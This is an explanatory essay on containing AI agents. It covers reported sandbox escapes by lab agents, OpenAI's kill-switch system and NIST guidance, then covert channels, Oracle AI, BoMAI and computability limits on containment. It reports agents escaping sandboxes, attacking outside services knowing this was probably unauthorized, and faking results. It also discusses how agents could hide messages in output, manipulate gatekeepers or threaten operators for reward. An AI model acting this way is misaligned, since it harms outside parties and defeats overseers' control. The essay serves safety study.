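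Anthropic judged the harm minimal but restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. When Anthropic tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped all of them. This is weak evidence that the tools will stop future cases, because the engineers already knew what to look for.

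A network boundary can't prevent most of this misbehaviour, because the agent is allowed to visit the site. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes this point about an agent that handled gym reservations, explaining that its permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change.

### How quickly a run can be stopped

In August, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alerts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run.

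In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After someone cancels a job, the model can keep producing output for it for at most 35 seconds. This delay exists because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking every time. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests.

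The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If OpenAI's August limits still apply, they allow up to an hour between detection and the order to stop. A job with 700 agents would accumulate 700 hours of agent activity in that hour, compared with about seven in the 35 seconds.

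Stopping the model also may not stop programs an agent has already launched, because, according to CIOL, the underlying job can keep running without further output from the model. OpenAI would have no control over a program running on an outside server. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures for how often it has used the system.

### The American agencies' guide

On 16 October, NIST published a voluntary guide to such incidents with two other American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It contains ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to expect that agents will frequently find misconfigurations and flaws. They also want operators to give agents as little access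 as possible, discard infrastructure after one use and be able to shut agents down quickly.

Several practices address what went wrong in July. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. They should also check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work before restarting agents after an incident. One harmless request to an outside website before Anthropic's tests could have exposed the open connection. Such a check would have been less useful at OpenAI on 7 July, because nobody knew about the next flaw in the package server. A decoy or a working monitor might still have revealed the agents after they got through the server.

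The guide defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits, so it excludes actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticizes this exclusion and the guide's focus on laboratories. Its writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and that no victim was training or testing such an agent at the time. He wants organizations to keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems. His company may profit from this advice, but the delays he cites support it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the invented police tip, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

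### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Some critics blame the laboratories more than their agents' capabilities. In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson suggests that the escapes may reflect the companies' security philosophy. He describes AI safety as trying to keep models from doing harmful tasks, which is different from protecting the computers they run on.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI's response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He objects that a team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July but left a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched. Known engineering practices would have prevented both the unpatched kernel and the open connection at Anthropic. Models also escaped badly configured containers in a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute,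 and Claude Mythos Preview later saturated the public tasks.

Green's concerns go beyond configuration errors. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he compares the message board to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions on a shared service, and those instructions changed what other agents did. He argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents create the same conditions. Even if each sandbox were sound, instructions could still spread, because the agents need the shared service for their work.

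Others doubt that better engineering can keep up with capable agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blames the amount of software exposed to the agent, and notes that even a virtual display adds to it. This is a reason to prefer a microVM with few virtual devices, though it doesn't show that a microVM would contain such an agent.

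The configuration argument explains Anthropic's July incidents well, because the agents had an open connection and used only basic techniques against their targets. It explains less of OpenAI's case, because a review of the settings wouldn't have found flaws that nobody knew about. Ordinary engineering could still have reduced the damage, for example by limiting the package server's own connections, as GitLab recommends for mirrors.

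OpenAI concluded that no single control is reliable enough, so prevention, detection and response each need several independent controls. It has also added alignment training and more monitoring of models' written reasoning, but neither is a sure safeguard. Some of the July agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then helped anyway. Fortune also cites research by Anthropic and others showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals.

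These layers also depend on one another. A weak sandbox damages a model's alignment if the model learns during training that probing the sandbox brings rewards, and the model then probes the next sandbox harder. If it learns to hide its intentions, monitoring also becomes less effective.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Counts of incidents vary widely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. A TechRadar article counts about 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the real number is more than 80. These counts include different kinds of misbehaviour, and some cases have nothing to do with sandboxes.

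None of these counts comes with the number of runs in which the sandbox held. Anthropic's July review does give a total, with six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the affected machines had no working boundary to defeat. The total also doesn't show how many other runs had an open connection, or how many agents looked for one. To estimate a failure rate, a laboratory would have to count all the runs in which an agent tried to get past a working boundary, including failed attempts.

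OpenAI's report includes a few such failures. The agent with the impossible spreadsheet didn't get out on 8 May, and on 9 July network controls blocked another agent's connection before it found a different route. OpenAI published these details as part of its account of a much larger breach, and the owner of a sandbox that stops every attempt has no similar reason to investigate.

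## Can an agent be fully isolated and still be useful?

Even a perfect sandbox has to let some output through, because an agent is useful only if its results reach someone. The developer of the billing program needs at least the corrected function. But any output large enough for a correction can also contain a hidden message or a harmful change.

### Lampson's confinement problem

This difficulty is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might produce wrong results, which the customer could notice, but it might also pass the data to the program's owner, usually without any visible sign. The confinement problem is how to run any such program so that it can send information only to the customer.

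Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a program can leak:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. The program could encode private data in the amount.
- Covert channels, the unintended paths, include the program's effect on the computer's load.

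The categories overlap somewhat. On many systems, a program can't open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program could therefore signal ones and zeros by opening and closing a file, while an outsider tests whether the file is available. Lampson counted this as a storage channel, but Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list such locks as covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of properly working software, so fixing bugs won't necessarily remove it.

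Under Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, a program keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program. He rejected this as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Instead, he would let the program call programs that are trusted or themselves confined.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner could refuse the job. The operating system would make the program's visible activity follow a set pattern, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Since this can be inefficient, a customer who can tolerate some leakage could limit its rate instead. Such a limit covers only the channels that engineers have found, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify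 every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### How much a restricted answer can carry

If an observer can distinguish *N* different outcomes, each outcome conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. A system that must choose one of 1,024 answers therefore conveys at most 10 bits per answer, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the observer can also tell eight response times apart, there are 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 outcomes, and the limit rises to 13 bits.

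Over 1,000 answers, a program could leak at most 10,000 bits through the answers alone, or 13,000 bits if it also used their timing. At 8 bits per character, 13,000 bits could hold about 270 words of English. To leak a 128-bit encryption key, the program would need 13 answers without using timing, or 10 with it.

An engineer can close the timing channel by releasing answers on a fixed schedule, but every answer then takes as long as the slowest one. If answers usually take two seconds but occasionally take 60, a batch of 1,000 would take almost 17 hours instead of a little over half an hour. The software also needs something to send when no answer is ready in time, because silence would otherwise act as a 1,025th answer.

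Some tasks leave even less room for a message. Suppose a company asks for the two prime factors of a large number, smaller one first. Ordinary software can multiply them and reject any incorrect answer. Only one answer is right, so if the timing is fixed, the agent can choose only whether to give it, which conveys at most 1 bit. A repair to the billing program leaves more room because many versions would pass the tests, and the agent could hide a message in its choice of variable names or the order of its lines.

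The table shows how the limit affects the repair.

| Permitted output | Maximum information | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Nothing useful |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Confirm or reject the developer's guess about the fault |
| One of 1,024 answers | 10 bits | Point to a line in a file of 1,024 lines |
| 2,000 characters of code | 16,000 bits | Write the repair |

### Why a one-bit answer can do harm

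Limiting how much an agent can output is good at protecting secrets but can't protect people from bad advice. Suppose the developer asks a confined agent whether it is safe to delete an old customer database, and the agent wrongly answers yes. The answer contains only 1 bit, but the company could lose all of its records, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer.

A short list of possible answers still helps, because people can consider the consequences of each answer before they ask the question. If the developer asks which of 1,024 lines contains the fault, a wrong answer wastes some time. But if each answer triggers a different payment, one of them might empty the company's account. Checking answers one at a time is also less informative when they build on one another, because two in a row already have more than a million possible combinations.

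### Question-answering systems and containment

Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems far more capable than people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper covers physical barriers, manipulation of the people asking the questions, and which questions are safe to ask. The paper also discusses utility indifference, or designing a system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as being switched off.

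*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Under its definition, containment must stop the system from tampering with its environment without authorization and keep observations of the system accurate during testing. An agent that could edit its own test logs would break the second requirement without leaving the sandbox.

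They acknowledge that competitive AI projects would find the existing proposals too burdensome, but argue that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They also want developers to build containment early, so that it doesn't have to work perfectly on the first attempt. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), aims to help researchers build reliable sandboxes for programs of every level of intelligence. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) objects that the language for describing AGI and its containment was too undeveloped for practical use.

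A common objection is that a confined system could persuade someone to release it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) recounts five role-playing experiments that Eliezer Yudkowsky reported in 2002. Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to convince a person playing the gatekeeper to let him out, using only a text chat. He succeeded three times. This shows that people can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, but five games with no real AI can't establish how often a real system would succeed.

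One option is to limit the agent to yes-or-no answers, an idea of Yampolskiy's that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) cite in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A single "yes" can't contain an argument for releasing the agent. But the limit makes the agent much less useful, and the people who read its answers may want to relax the limit. An organization could reduce the risk of this happening by giving control of the limit to someone who never communicates with the agent.

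Another proposal is to keep an advanced AI inside a simulated world until researchers understand how it behaves. Fox points out that a system with no information about the real world can't help with any real problem.

### A boxed agent that gains nothing by getting out

A designer can try to remove an agent's reason to influence the outside world, instead of blocking every attempt. An agent that maximizes reward may learn to take control of whatever supplies the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical agent designed to avoid this, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

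BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. A new episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

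BoMAI is short-sighted because it chooses its actions only to maximize the total reward in the current episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth up to one point. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after six steps, it gets at most 6 points instead of 10. It might convince the operator to do something outside that would give it more power, but by then the episode's rewards are final. Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the total BoMAI is trying to maximize.

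BoMAI keeps its memory between episodes, which Lampson's rule would forbid. It uses this memory to learn how its actions affect its rewards. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, though less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The argument about rewards has a gap, because BoMAI acts on what it believes about the world. It might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator entered. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both beliefs fit everything BoMAI has seen. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that would later change the stored number.

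Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to:

*β*^*ℓ*, where 0 < *β* < 1

If *β* is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, other things being equal. They expect a model that tracks the outside world during an episode to need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

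The proof depends on four assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The possibilities that BoMAI considers include a true model of the world and the mentor's actual way of choosing actions.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward needs more memory than a true model.

The third assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the fourth assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents in a collection of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this finding is only loosely related to the assumption.

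The proof shows that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops seeking outside influence approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0, but it doesn't establish how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough to make plans for the outside world, but they call this argument informal.

Even an agent with no goals in the outside world can give bad answers. BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and its answers are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal. They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because the operators can discover the fault and try again. Trying again works for a billing repair tested on a copy, but not for advice that causes irreversible damage the first time someone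 follows it.

BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it couldn't carry out the threat if the operator did nothing after leaving the room. But a company would run such a system to act on its answers, so doing nothing would defeat the purpose of running it.

### The argument from computability

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible in principle. They rely on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument has four steps:

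1. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Since no procedure can do this for every *T* and *I*, the checker can't exist.

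Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

The proof is sound, but it depends on having to cover every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, argues that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops, for example, is easy to predict. CSER also argues that developers could build an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but accepts that complex systems may still be hard to predict in practice.

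Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit. In their paper, they explain that the halting problem doesn't prevent predicting whether some programs will stop, and they allow for approximate solutions with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. Their 2016 preprint lacked these passages. The Max Planck Society still announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond what the theorem proves.

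Their definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because the controller has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm, but the system would be useless. A more practical controller allows only what it can prove harmless, so it also blocks some harmless actions, as CaMeLoT does when it rejects a safe plan. The theorem therefore rules out combining perfect safety with perfect usefulness for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't rule out a safe system that is less useful than it could be.

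Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Fox objects that containment depends on how a program works as well as on its output. Two programs can give identical answers while one briefly writes a secret into memory that an outsider can read, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover that difference. But Fox's objection doesn't affect the direct argument from the halting problem, and he still suspects that no general test for containment exists.

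### Checking the boundary instead of the agent

Lampson described confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. An engineer can therefore limit what a program sends out without predicting what it will do. The computability proof relies on the same idea when it treats *T* as harmless because *T* is isolated from the outside world.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it can help contain a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted kinds of program, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and the whole world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence itself. But the software that enforces the boundary can be far simpler, and CSER notes that researchers have already proved that an operating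 system was implemented correctly.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, instead propose making the AI itself easier to verify. They accept that no procedure can check every possible model, so they would build AI from a finite set of operations already proven safe and guarantee that it always stops. Today's language models are trained rather than assembled from proven parts, so this approach would require a different kind of system.

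Haider argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A boundary can work even if the agent isn't fully predictable. For the billing repair, a short program could accept a whole number from 1 to 1,024, reject everything else and release the number at a fixed time. An engineer could prove that this program works as specified whatever the agent does. But the developer would still have to check whether the line with that number is faulty and write the repair.
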